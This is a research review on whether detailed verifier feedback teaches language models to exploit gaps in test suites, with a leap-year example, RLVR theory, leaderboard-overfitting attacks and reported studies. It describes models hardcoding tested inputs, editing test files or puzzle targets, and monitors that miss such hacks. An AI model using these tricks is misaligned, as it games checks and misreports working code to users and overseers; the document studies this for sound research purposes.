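# Does Richer Verifier Feedback Teach Models to Exploit Gaps in the Specification?

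## What is a verifier, and what can it tell a model?

A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an AI model's output. For code, it is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. For a proof in the formal language Lean, it is Lean's proof checker. For a plan, it is a plan validator, a program that runs through the steps and checks whether they reach the goal. Developers use verifiers to grade and train language models because the models now write more than people could read.

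A verifier can return only a verdict, or it can also explain which test failed, on what input, and with what error message. These explanations help a model correct mistakes, but they also describe the check in detail, and the model may be able to use those details to pass without doing the task. Studies of whether this happens use the word "feedback" for several different things.

### Three tests for a leap-year function

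Suppose someone asks a model for a function `is_leap(year)` that returns True for leap years and False otherwise. This request is the specification, the statement of the task. The intent is what the person wants, whether or not they wrote it down. Here it is the Gregorian calendar's rule: leap years are divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The specification doesn't say which calendar to use, and in the older Julian calendar 1900 was a leap year. Such omissions are normal. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every verifier is only a proxy for intent, partly because people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission.

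The verifier in the example is a suite of three tests. They require False for 2023, True for 2024 and True for 2000. Two quite different programs pass:

```python
def is_leap(year):          # an honest attempt
    return year % 4 == 0

def is_leap(year):          # a lookup of the tested inputs
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The honest attempt is missing part of the leap-year rule, so it gives the wrong answer for 1900. The lookup contains no rule and fails on almost all leap years, including 2028. Both are accepted errors, outputs that the verifier accepts although they fail the intent. They pass because of a loophole, a gap between the verifier and the intent. The suite has no year like 1900, and it has so few leap years that a program can list them.

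Loopholes of this kind are old. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, describes the case of GenProg, a program that repaired code by simulated evolution. GenProg had to sort a list, but the check covered only whether the output was in order, so a solution that returned an empty list passed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a recent counterpart to the lookup, in which models that should have inferred a general rule from labelled examples often passed by just listing each example's label. Weak test suites are not rare. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, which found that the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

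### What the model reads after a failure

Suppose the model's first attempt is `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. It treats every century year as a non-leap year, so it fails on 2000 and passes the other two tests. The level of feedback determines what the model learns from this attempt.

| Level of feedback | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Rejected |
| Partial credit | 2 of 3 tests passed |
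| Names of failing tests | `test_century_year` failed |
| Failing input with expected output | `is_leap(2000)` returned False, expected True |
| Full test source | All three years with their expected answers |

Pass/fail feedback carries one bit per attempt, and partial credit adds the number of tests passed. Detailed feedback can include test names, failing inputs or the tests' source code. A failing input such as the year 2000 is also a counterexample, meaning a specific input on which the output breaks a stated requirement.

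Given that counterexample, the model can repair its program in several ways. It can add the 400-year rule, which is correct. It can delete the clause about centuries, which produces the honest attempt above and gets 1900 wrong. Or it can add a line that returns True for 2000, which leaves 2400 wrong. The verifier accepts all three repairs. To write the complete lookup, the model needs every tested input. The full source provides them all at once, and a series of counterexamples could provide them one at a time.

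Real systems mix these levels. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a bare failure from an assertion message that gives observed and expected values, and from a stack trace, which shows where in the program the failure occurred. It adds that richer feedback can also be longer, noisier or more expensive. The sample message in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) names the error (a division by zero), gives the line of code and prints the last input the program received. Such a message reveals a test input, whether or not anyone meant it to. The agents in *EvilGenie* see even more, because they can open the file of visible test cases, and after a failure the test script prints the input, the actual output and the expected output.

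### Three routes from feedback to behaviour

Feedback can be a reward number used in training, or text that the model reads while it works on a task. Training can also build the effect of text feedback into the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.

The reward number is the basis of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, took the usual method of training on human preferences and replaced its reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like, with a verification function. The function compares the model's answer with a known solution or checks it against a stated constraint. In *Tulu 3*, a verifiably correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer 0, less a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. An optimiser then adjusted the model's weights to make rewarded answers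 more likely, using roughly 30,000 prompts. Many later systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so a group in which every answer fails gives no signal. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as often less noisy than human preferences, but sparse and usually limited to a narrow notion of quality.

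Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) express the method's weak point as a formula in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide all outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If the model produces a correct output with probability *g* and an accepted error with probability *h*, and each accepted output earns 1, its expected reward is *g* + *h*. Training raises this sum, but the reward doesn't depend on how the sum is divided between correct outputs and accepted errors. In the leap-year task, for example, the correct rule, the honest attempt and the lookup all earn 1.

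Text feedback works differently in a refinement loop, where the model makes repeated attempts at one task and reads feedback on each attempt before making the next. Coding agents commonly work this way. The model's weights do not change, so if it adds a special case for the year 2000, the trick does not carry over to later tasks unless something else preserves it.

Training can also make the effect of text feedback last, so that it shapes later answers to prompts that contain no feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied standard reinforcement learning to two-step dialogues (attempt, critique, second attempt). The second attempts improved but the first attempts hardly did, so the model had become better at using a critique but little better at the task without one. They then trained the model to produce,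 on its first attempt, the kind of answer it had written after reading the critique. Hübotter and colleagues use a related method, in which the same model, with the error message added to its prompt, re-evaluates each token (roughly, each word fragment) of its own failed attempt. Training then pulls the original model, which doesn't see the error message, toward those revised judgements.

Evidence about one of these routes is weak evidence about another. An agent that special-cases the year 2000 after reading a failure message has not acquired a habit just by doing so. A model that does have the habit may have learned it from rewards alone.

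### Revealing more about a check, or adding to it

People call a verifier "richer" in two senses. It may reveal more about a fixed check, as in the table above, which changes the model's chance of writing a program that passes but not which programs pass. It may also add requirements, which shrinks the set of programs that pass, even if the model still sees only "accepted" or "rejected". For example, a test for 1900 would reject the honest attempt, and a test for 2028 would reject the lookup.

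In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole code repository from a written description, normally without seeing the test suite. When the researchers revealed all the tests, scores rose substantially, though the overall score did not exceed 60%. The rise alone does not show how much came from clearer requirements and how much from fitting the tests.

Zhang's experiment changes the requirements instead. It trains the same models on the same tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The reward is based on either the original suite, with about 3 tests per task, or the extra tests from MBPP+, with about 105, which replace the original tests. Both suites return only pass or fail, so the experiment bears on how thorough a check should be but leaves open what the model should be told about it.

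### Finding a loophole, using it and learning it

A model finds a loophole when it first produces an output that passes through the gap. This can happen by accident, as in the honest attempt at `is_leap`. The model uses the loophole when it submits such an output as its answer to a task. It learns the loophole when training makes it more likely to produce such outputs later, on the same task or on new ones.

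*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between use and learning. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle that a model can solve honestly or cheat on by editing the test file or the puzzle itself. OpenAI's o4-mini produced worked examples for training other models. It occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2% of the examples that passed the tests were cheats. Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models on those examples and then with RLVR. Before any of this training, one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, exploited the tests in 4% of its passing solutions on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. Afterwards it did so in 41%, mostly by copying values from the visible tests, a different trick from the one in the puzzle.

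However, a high rate of accepted errors after training does not by itself show that the model learned to make them during training. Zhang also sampled the untrained models and found that they already produced the same wrong programs that the weak test suite later rewarded. This baseline is needed to distinguish errors learned from the reward from those the model already made.

### How researchers measure exploitation

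The most common tool is a set of held-out tests, which cover the same task but which the model never sees or receives feedback from. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may have exploited gaps in the visible tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that sorted tasks by keyword and applied a ready-made playbook for each visible category. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

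Held-out tests catch only the errors they happen to cover. If the only held-out test for `is_leap` is 1900, the honest attempt fails and the lookup passes, because it happens to return False for 1900. If the test is 2028 instead, the lookup fails and the honest attempt passes. Of 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests, Gabor and colleagues judged seven to be reward hacking and three to be rough heuristics. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests. The held-out suite can itself be wrong. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger suite and confirmed a real bug in just under half.

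Another approach is to set a task that nobody can pass honestly. If the suite required True for 2023, a program could pass only by violating the stated task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives models programming problems in which one test expects a wrong output. The model gets three attempts, sees expected and actual outputs after each, and by default may decline to submit. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of altered coding tasks, uses the same approach. This makes gaming easy to detect, but it shows only how models behave when honest work cannot succeed, and a model may reasonably take the odd test as part of what the user wants. Gabor and colleagues consider cheating on solvable problems arguably more worrying.

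Researchers also inspect the output by reading the code, checking whether the model edited the test files, or asking a second model to judge. A quick look at the code would reveal the lookup, and inspection can also catch problems that test scores miss. *Building to the Test* (2026) found agents passing the tests even though the library they had been asked for was unused or missing. Judges also make mistakes. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 as judge wrongly flagged about 1% of submissions and missed 16.7% of the hacks, and most of its errors were on problems with faulty tests. The monitor that Khalifa and colleagues used agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60 to 0.81.

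The choice of instrument reflects a disagreement about whether unintended overfitting counts as reward hacking. Broadly, reward hacking, or specification gaming, means gaining reward or test passes through accepted errors. Moya and colleagues call every accepted error a "hack", and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, count any amount by which the pass rate on visible tests exceeds the rate on held-out tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) refers to an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which also doesn't require an intent to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues object that ordinary bugs produce the same pattern of passes and failures, and they count only what their monitor flags as an exploit. The Qwen Team takes an intermediate position. It reserves the term for active exploitation, as opposed to passive gaps in the tests, but lists overfitting to visible tests as a hacking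 behaviour.

Some of these researchers would therefore count the honest attempt at `is_leap` as reward hacking, while others would call it a bug. Under the broad definition, a model that often makes such mistakes can have a high hacking rate without ever writing a lookup.

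## Why might a more informative check be easier to overfit?

A verifier's tests cover only a sample of the inputs a program might receive. A program that passes them may work in general, or it may only fit the sample. Fitting the sample gets easier when a model can revise its program after each round of feedback, because each round reveals something about the particular tests.

Statisticians have studied this problem since the mid-2010s under the name adaptive data analysis. Their usual example is a machine learning competition, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a leaderboard shows their scores. The leaderboard corresponds to the verifier. The theory limits how much entrants can overfit by using repeated feedback, and that limit loosens quickly as the feedback gets richer. Entrants in real competitions have mostly overfitted much less than the theory allows.

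### How repeated scores leak the answers

Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, gives entrants the test inputs but keeps the labels secret. It scores each submission on one part of the test set and shows that score on a public leaderboard. The rest of the test set stays private as held-out data and determines the final ranking.

Suppose the public part of the test set has *n* examples. If someone fixes *k* classifiers before seeing any score, all *k* scores will be close to the true accuracies, with a largest error on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). But entrants use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a simple strategy of that kind can inflate a score by as much as √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the two formulas give about 0.03 and 0.32, ignoring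 constant factors. Overfitting that comes from reusing a test set in this way is called adaptive overfitting.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no labels, keeps the lists that score above 0.5, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each kept list matches the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates the attack on 1,000 examples, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. On examples outside the leaderboard, the same vote is no better than chance.

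Nobody would submit random labels by accident. Freedman's attack looks much more like ordinary work. Its name comes from Freedman's paradox, the observation that irrelevant variables can appear important when an analyst picks the best of many. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, set out the steps:

1. Fit a separate small regression model for each feature in the training data.
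2. Submit all of these models to the leaderboard.
3. Keep the features whose models scored best.
4. Fit one larger model that uses all of those features.

One experiment used 300 measurements from brain scans, with the outcomes shuffled so that no measurement could predict them. As the final model took in more features, up to 30, its error fell on the public leaderboard but rose on the final test set.

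### The Ladder

Both attacks need a score for every submission, including the poor ones. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, withholds most of those scores. For each submission it does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error on the test set, without showing it.
2. It compares this error with the best one published so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed margin η, it publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
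4. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

An entrant therefore gets the same answer whether the new model is slightly better, slightly worse or useless. The random-label attack soon stops yielding information, because after a few lucky lists of random labels, another one rarely beats the record by the required margin.

Blum and Hardt measure success by "leaderboard error", the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best error and the true error of the best submission so far. They prove that the Ladder keeps it to the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) with high probability, whatever strategy the entrant uses. The number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside the logarithm, so thousands of extra attempts raise the bound only slightly. But because of the cube root, the bound shrinks slowly as the number of examples, *n*, grows. Zheng estimates that a leaderboard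 accurate to 0.1 needs about 1,000 examples, and one accurate to 0.01 needs about a million.

The Ladder still releases information when a submission sets a record, and later attacks exploit this. Chaibub Neto and colleagues submit one model per feature, note which feature caused the last improvement, add it to every model and start again. They simulated this with 1,000 useless features and 120 samples, about a third of which were used for the leaderboard. Ten rounds brought the published error down to around 0.4, while the true error was close to 1. The attack depends on a small test set and on entrants being free to make many submissions, since it took nearly 10,000.

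Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a way to make the majority-vote attack work again. The attacker needs some easy examples with known labels, and answers more of them correctly as the attack proceeds, so that new random guesses can beat the best score so far and keep getting feedback. Hardt's Shaky Ladder counters this by adding random noise to both the comparison and the published error. This improves the guarantee from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard whose published scores stay close to the exact ones can do better than *n*^(−1/3). Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related defence, which gives access to the test data only through differential privacy, a technique that limits what an answer can reveal about any single data point.

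Adding noise to feedback works better for scores than for software tests, because a slightly wrong score is still useful, but a counterexample with a wrong expected value would mislead a model that is honestly trying to fix its code.

Brief feedback can also be exploited. Zheng considers a leaderboard that shows exact ranks but no scores. An attacker with two accounts can change one label at a time and see whether one account overtakes the other. Each submission reveals very little, but with enough of them the attacker can recover every label. The risk therefore depends on how much the feedback reveals across all attempts.

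### Counting the programs that feedback can produce

We can quantify how far a program's pass rate on a test suite can exceed its true pass rate, which is the share of all the inputs people care about on which it would pass. Suppose the suite has *n* tests, drawn independently from those inputs.

For a program written without any feedback, the probability that the excess is greater than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.

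With feedback the final program depends on the tests, so the inequality no longer applies directly. But the program depends on them only through the feedback. If the whole history of feedback can take at most *T* different forms, the model can end with at most *T* different programs. (This treats the model's random choices as settled beforehand.) In principle someone could list all *T* programs before drawing a single test, and the inequality holds for each program on that list. The chance that at least one has an excess above ε is then at most *T* times as large, or *T* · exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is no more than

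√( ln(*T*/δ) / (2*n*) )

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version that also covers pass rates that come out too low, which replaces *T* with 2*T*. The proof for the Ladder uses the same count. With a margin of η, the published error can improve only about 1/η times, so a record of when it improved, and to what value, describes the whole history. A smaller margin makes the scores more precise but allows more histories, and the best trade-off gives the cube root.

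Now suppose a suite has 100 tests and δ is 0.05. The model makes up to ten attempts, reads feedback on each, and then submits a final program. Under pass/fail feedback, it stops at the first attempt that passes and submits that program.

| Feedback on each attempt | Possible histories (*T*) | Largest excess pass rate | Lowest true rate of a program that passes all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.12 | 97% |
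| Pass/fail, stopping at the first pass | 11 | 0.16 | 95% |
| Number of tests passed | 101¹⁰ | 0.50 | 61% |
| One failing input, out of 10,000 possible | 10,001¹⁰ | 0.69 | 39% |
| Pass or fail for every test | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.87 | 0.1% |

Under pass/fail feedback, the first pass can come at any of the ten attempts or not at all, which makes 11 possible histories. If the feedback is the number of tests passed, from 0 to 100, each attempt has 101 possible results. If it is a full list of test results, each attempt has 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, and ten attempts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound for ten attempts with full lists is 1.87, which is uninformative because one pass rate cannot exceed another by more than 1. With full lists, the bound is already above 1 after three attempts.

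The last column uses a sharper calculation for verifiers that require a perfect result. It replaces the exponential in the argument above with *q*¹⁰⁰, the probability that a program with true pass rate *q* passes all 100 tests. This improves the guarantees but does not change their order.

Extra attempts raise the bound much less than more detailed feedback does. With pass/fail feedback, 10,000 attempts would raise it only to about 0.25, while a single full list of results raises it to 0.60.

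Larger test sets limit overfitting even in long searches. Bertran and colleagues let AI agents build machine learning models and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. Fifty submissions with seven improvements allow about 14 million possible histories of feedback. With 5,000 test examples, their bound on the error is still only 4.7 percentage points.

### What the bound leaves out

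The bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict how much a model will overfit. It counts every program the feedback could lead to, including ones no real model would write. It also treats all messages alike. A message such as "division by zero in line 12" increases the number of possible histories just as a failing input does, but it is much less useful for writing a lookup table of the tested inputs.

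The argument also assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the intended uses, but people who write software tests usually choose the cases by hand. In the leap-year example from the previous section, the lookup that returns True only for 2000 and 2024 is wrong for nearly a quarter of all years, so its chance of passing 100 random tests is about one in a trillion. The honest attempt, `year % 4 == 0`, is wrong for only three years in every 400, so it passes 100 random tests with probability 0.47. This doesn't contradict the bound, since the attempt's true pass rate is above 99%. But the program still fails the intent, and an error this infrequent can be serious when the intent depends on rare inputs.

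The bound does not account for flaws that all the tests share, because it only compares the tests in the suite with further tests of the same kind. If the expected answers all follow the Julian calendar, the honest attempt will pass any number of tests. A program that edits the test file will also pass, however many there are. Adding more tests of the same kind does not close the gap between what they check and what was intended.

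Two further assumptions are that the test suite stays fixed and that the model gets information about the tests only through the feedback. Counterexample-guided synthesis breaks the first, because it keeps adding new failing cases to the suite. The second is false if the model memorised the test data during its original training, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. This is hard to rule out for language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that evaluators neither know nor control what data such models are trained on.

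### How much real competitions overfit

The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with over 35,000. It found little sign of adaptive overfitting. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was mostly within two percentage points and was positive about as often as negative, as chance would produce. Among the top tenth of submissions, whose entrants had probably adapted most to the public scores, the effects were usually below one percentage point.

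Five of the 34 had larger gaps. Four of these had very small test sets or data from very few people, and one public test set had only 90 examples. In the fifth, the public and private parts differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues therefore don't count the five as adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against it.

Individual entrants do sometimes overfit. In a Kaggle challenge on detecting the Higgs boson, the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, ranks them against the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

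Model rankings have held up on benchmarks outside Kaggle too. Mania and colleagues describe a replication in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used image benchmarks. Accuracy generally dropped on the new images, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. If the newer models had mainly learned the quirks of the old test sets, their lead should have shrunk or vanished on the new images.

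Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is much smaller than the theory allows because many analysts in effect run the Ladder on themselves. They check only whether a score clearly beats their previous best and ignore the rest of the information in it. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the submissions. ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, so another model adds few new chances to fit the test set by luck. Mania and colleagues expect several such explanations to work together.

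Bertran and colleagues propose a third explanation, that successful strategies are simple, and tested it on AI agents. Agents based on Claude Opus built models for eight datasets and saw a numerical score on a validation set after each attempt. Their results on that set stayed close to their results on held-out data. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each improvement from a description of at most 32 tokens, with no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A description that short can hold little detail about individual validation examples, so most of the gains must have come from generally good choices.

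The agents also didn't need numeric scores. When Bertran and colleagues replaced the score with one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far, the agents did as well or slightly better on held-out data for all eight datasets.

The same kind of agent overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the individual validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a verifier that reveals its tests. But the experiment changed the instructions as well as the access, and for several tasks it also used smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. It therefore shows that capable agents can exploit full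 access when pushed to, but not how much the access alone contributed.

The good record of competitions is only partly reassuring about code. A Kaggle entrant typically sees one number that summarises thousands of examples, while a coding model may see the exact input that failed and the answer the test expects. The model's test suite is also usually far smaller than 10,000 tests, even when it has been enlarged like those in MBPP+. Kaggle entrants have a reason to avoid overfitting because they know a private test set will decide the result, whereas a model in training is often rewarded on the same tests it is fitting.

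### Detail also shows where honest work went wrong

Chaibub Neto and colleagues object to the usual precautions against overfitting in competitions, such as rounding scores and limiting submissions, because these also make it harder for entrants to improve their models. The same objection applies to withholding failing inputs from a model that writes code. A failing input shows the model where its program is wrong, and without it the model has a harder time correcting the rule as well as adding a special case.

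Detailed feedback can therefore increase both the number of correct programs and the number of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with pass/fail feedback solves 30 tasks in 100 correctly and gets 5 wrong programs accepted. With detailed feedback, it solves 60 and gets 8 wrong programs accepted. The number of wrong programs accepted has risen by more than half, but their share of all accepted programs has fallen from 14% to 12%. The detail would look harmful to someone who counts exploits per task, but helpful to someone who has to rely on the accepted programs.

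The counting bound limits only the gap between the measured and the true pass rate, so a model that gets detailed feedback may have a much weaker guarantee and still write better programs.

How much honest work suffers from less detailed feedback depends on the task. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle competition from 1,785 submissions, and found no statistically significant difference from Kaggle's own rankings. However, the entrants had seen Kaggle's full scores while building their models, so this doesn't show how well they would have done with less feedback. The one-bit experiment by Bertran and colleagues is better evidence because the agents worked without the scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from whether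 the result improved.

Debugging with pass/fail feedback often gives the model no running best to improve on, because a program with one wrong branch gets the same rejection as a program with nothing right. Even after ten rejections, the model may have no idea where to look. Detailed feedback is therefore probably more useful in code than it was in those eight modelling tasks, both for making honest repairs and for adding special cases.

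## How does reward alone teach a loophole, and does partial credit speed it up?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a pass/fail reward is enough to teach a model to exploit a loophole, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. The model doesn't need to read anything about the tests.

Partial credit gives training more information, because it also ranks the failed programs. This could speed up or slow down how quickly a model learns a loophole, depending on whether the loophole earns the full reward at once or a little at a time.

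### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues start from the formula given earlier, in which the expected pass/fail reward is *g* + *h*, the probability of a correct output plus the probability of an accepted error. They ask when *q* = *h*/(*g* + *h*), the share of accepted outputs that are errors, will grow. They model training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the weights move smoothly, with no sampling noise, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

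For each group of outputs, some direction of change in the weights raises the group's probability fastest. (Strictly, it is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability.) Call this direction C for correct outputs, E for accepted errors and R for rejected outputs. Writing *p* for *g* + *h*, the direction in which training moves the weights works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) · [ (C − R) + *q*(E − C) ]

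The first part of the bracket moves the model from rejected outputs towards correct ones. The second part pulls it from correct outputs towards accepted errors, and the pull is stronger when *q* is already large. The share *q* grows when the whole movement points, on balance, from C towards E. This gives the condition

(E − C)·(C − R) + *q*‖E − C‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose rejected leap-year programs tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and lookups of the tested years shortest. An update towards shorter programs then favours correct programs over rejected ones, but it also favours lookups over correct programs. If correct programs were the shortest, the term would be negative and would hold the lookups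 back.

The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. It is zero when the same update raises both groups equally. With the directions fixed, it grows with *q*, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely. But the condition describes only a single moment in training, because the directions change as the model changes, and growth can stop.

The number of correct answers can still increase as errors make up a growing share of accepted answers, because the total number of accepted answers is growing too. Correctness falls only when the shift towards errors outweighs that growth. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple one-step decision problem, reward and correctness rose together when errors initially made up 10% of accepted outputs. When errors started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout while the reward kept rising.

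They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint produced an accepted error, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on demonstrations that were 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% answers the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

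This experiment makes cheating unusually easy by putting a hint in every prompt and demonstrating how to use it. It shows how far the process can go, but provides little evidence of how often it starts.

### Why the training record cannot expose the errors

Suppose two people train the same model on the leap-year task with the same three tests, but one wants the Gregorian calendar and the other wants the Julian. The program `year % 4 == 0` is correct only for the Julian user, and the program with the full 400-year rule is correct only for the Gregorian user, because 1900 is a leap year in the Julian calendar but not in the Gregorian. The verifier accepts both programs in both training runs. If the runs also use the same random numbers, their sampled programs, verdicts and weight updates will all be identical.

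Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. A monitor with access only to the training record raises an alarm equally often whether or not accepted errors exist. Even given that some exist, it can't determine where they are. For any accepted output, the monitor's label is wrong at least half the time under some intent compatible with the verifier. No automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct outputs rarer. In the example, an update that replaces `year % 4 == 0` with the 400-year rule helps one user and harms the other.

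The theorems concern pass/fail verdicts, but the proof uses only the fact that these verdicts don't depend on the user's true intent. The argument therefore extends to any feedback computed without knowledge of the intent, however detailed. The number of tests passed, the failing inputs, the error messages and even the full test source would be the same for the Julian and the Gregorian user. A new test for 1900 would distinguish the two users, because whoever writes its expected answer must know which calendar the user wants.

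These are worst-case results, and common sense can often do better. The guarantees would have to hold for every intent compatible with the verifier, including that of a user who really wants True for 2000 and 2024 and False for everything else. A reviewer who reads the lookup can dismiss that possibility by using knowledge about what people want from leap-year functions, which the feedback did not supply.

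Moya and colleagues propose to supply such knowledge through audits, where someone who can judge correctness labels some of the accepted outputs. Their correction lowers the probability of the outputs labeled wrong, but first removes any part of that adjustment that would change how fast overall acceptance grows. Acceptance is *g* + *h*, so whatever the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

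On the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when the audits covered every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors the model produces. A quarter was probably enough here because the errors were so alike that discouraging the model from copying one hint also discouraged it from copying the others. Errors with many different causes could need many more audits.

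### What models learned from pass/fail reward

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports a controlled test of whether reward alone can teach a loophole. The model reads descriptions of toy trains, some going east and some west, and must give a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also labels every example correctly, so the ordinary verifier accepts it. A stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars before it checks the answer. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because its names no longer match any trains.

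Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were trained for about 500 steps with the same settings, one with an ordinary verifier and the other with a strict one. With the ordinary verifier, the model's scores on the ordinary and strict checks rose together until around step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Each verifier had only one run, but the divergence is large. It came from what the verifiers checked, since neither gave the model an explanation with its verdict.

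The same test on finished models gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Across 1,000 tasks, models trained without RLVR never listed the trains. Neither did OLMo-3 32B, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, listed them 13 times. GPT-5 listed them four times, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano listed them 368 times. GPT-5 mini never listed them at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. The comparison between model families is uncertain because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

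The starting model also matters. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models directly with RLVR on their arithmetic puzzle, which a model can also pass by editing the puzzle or its test. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the others got better at solving the puzzle.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and, before RLVR, trained them on worked examples, about 1.2% of which were cheats. All of them still almost never cheated when RLVR began. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to 80 to 90% during training and were over 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

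Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 worked examples, using three smaller models. Cheating rose sharply sooner with a share of 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate near 80% in every case, while Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 45 to 52% with the larger shares.

The worked examples also influenced which trick a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, rewrote the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reward alone, changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could already do. Reward can only strengthen a trick that the model sometimes produces. A few worked examples can make a trick common enough for reward to strengthen, but some models produce one without seeing any examples.

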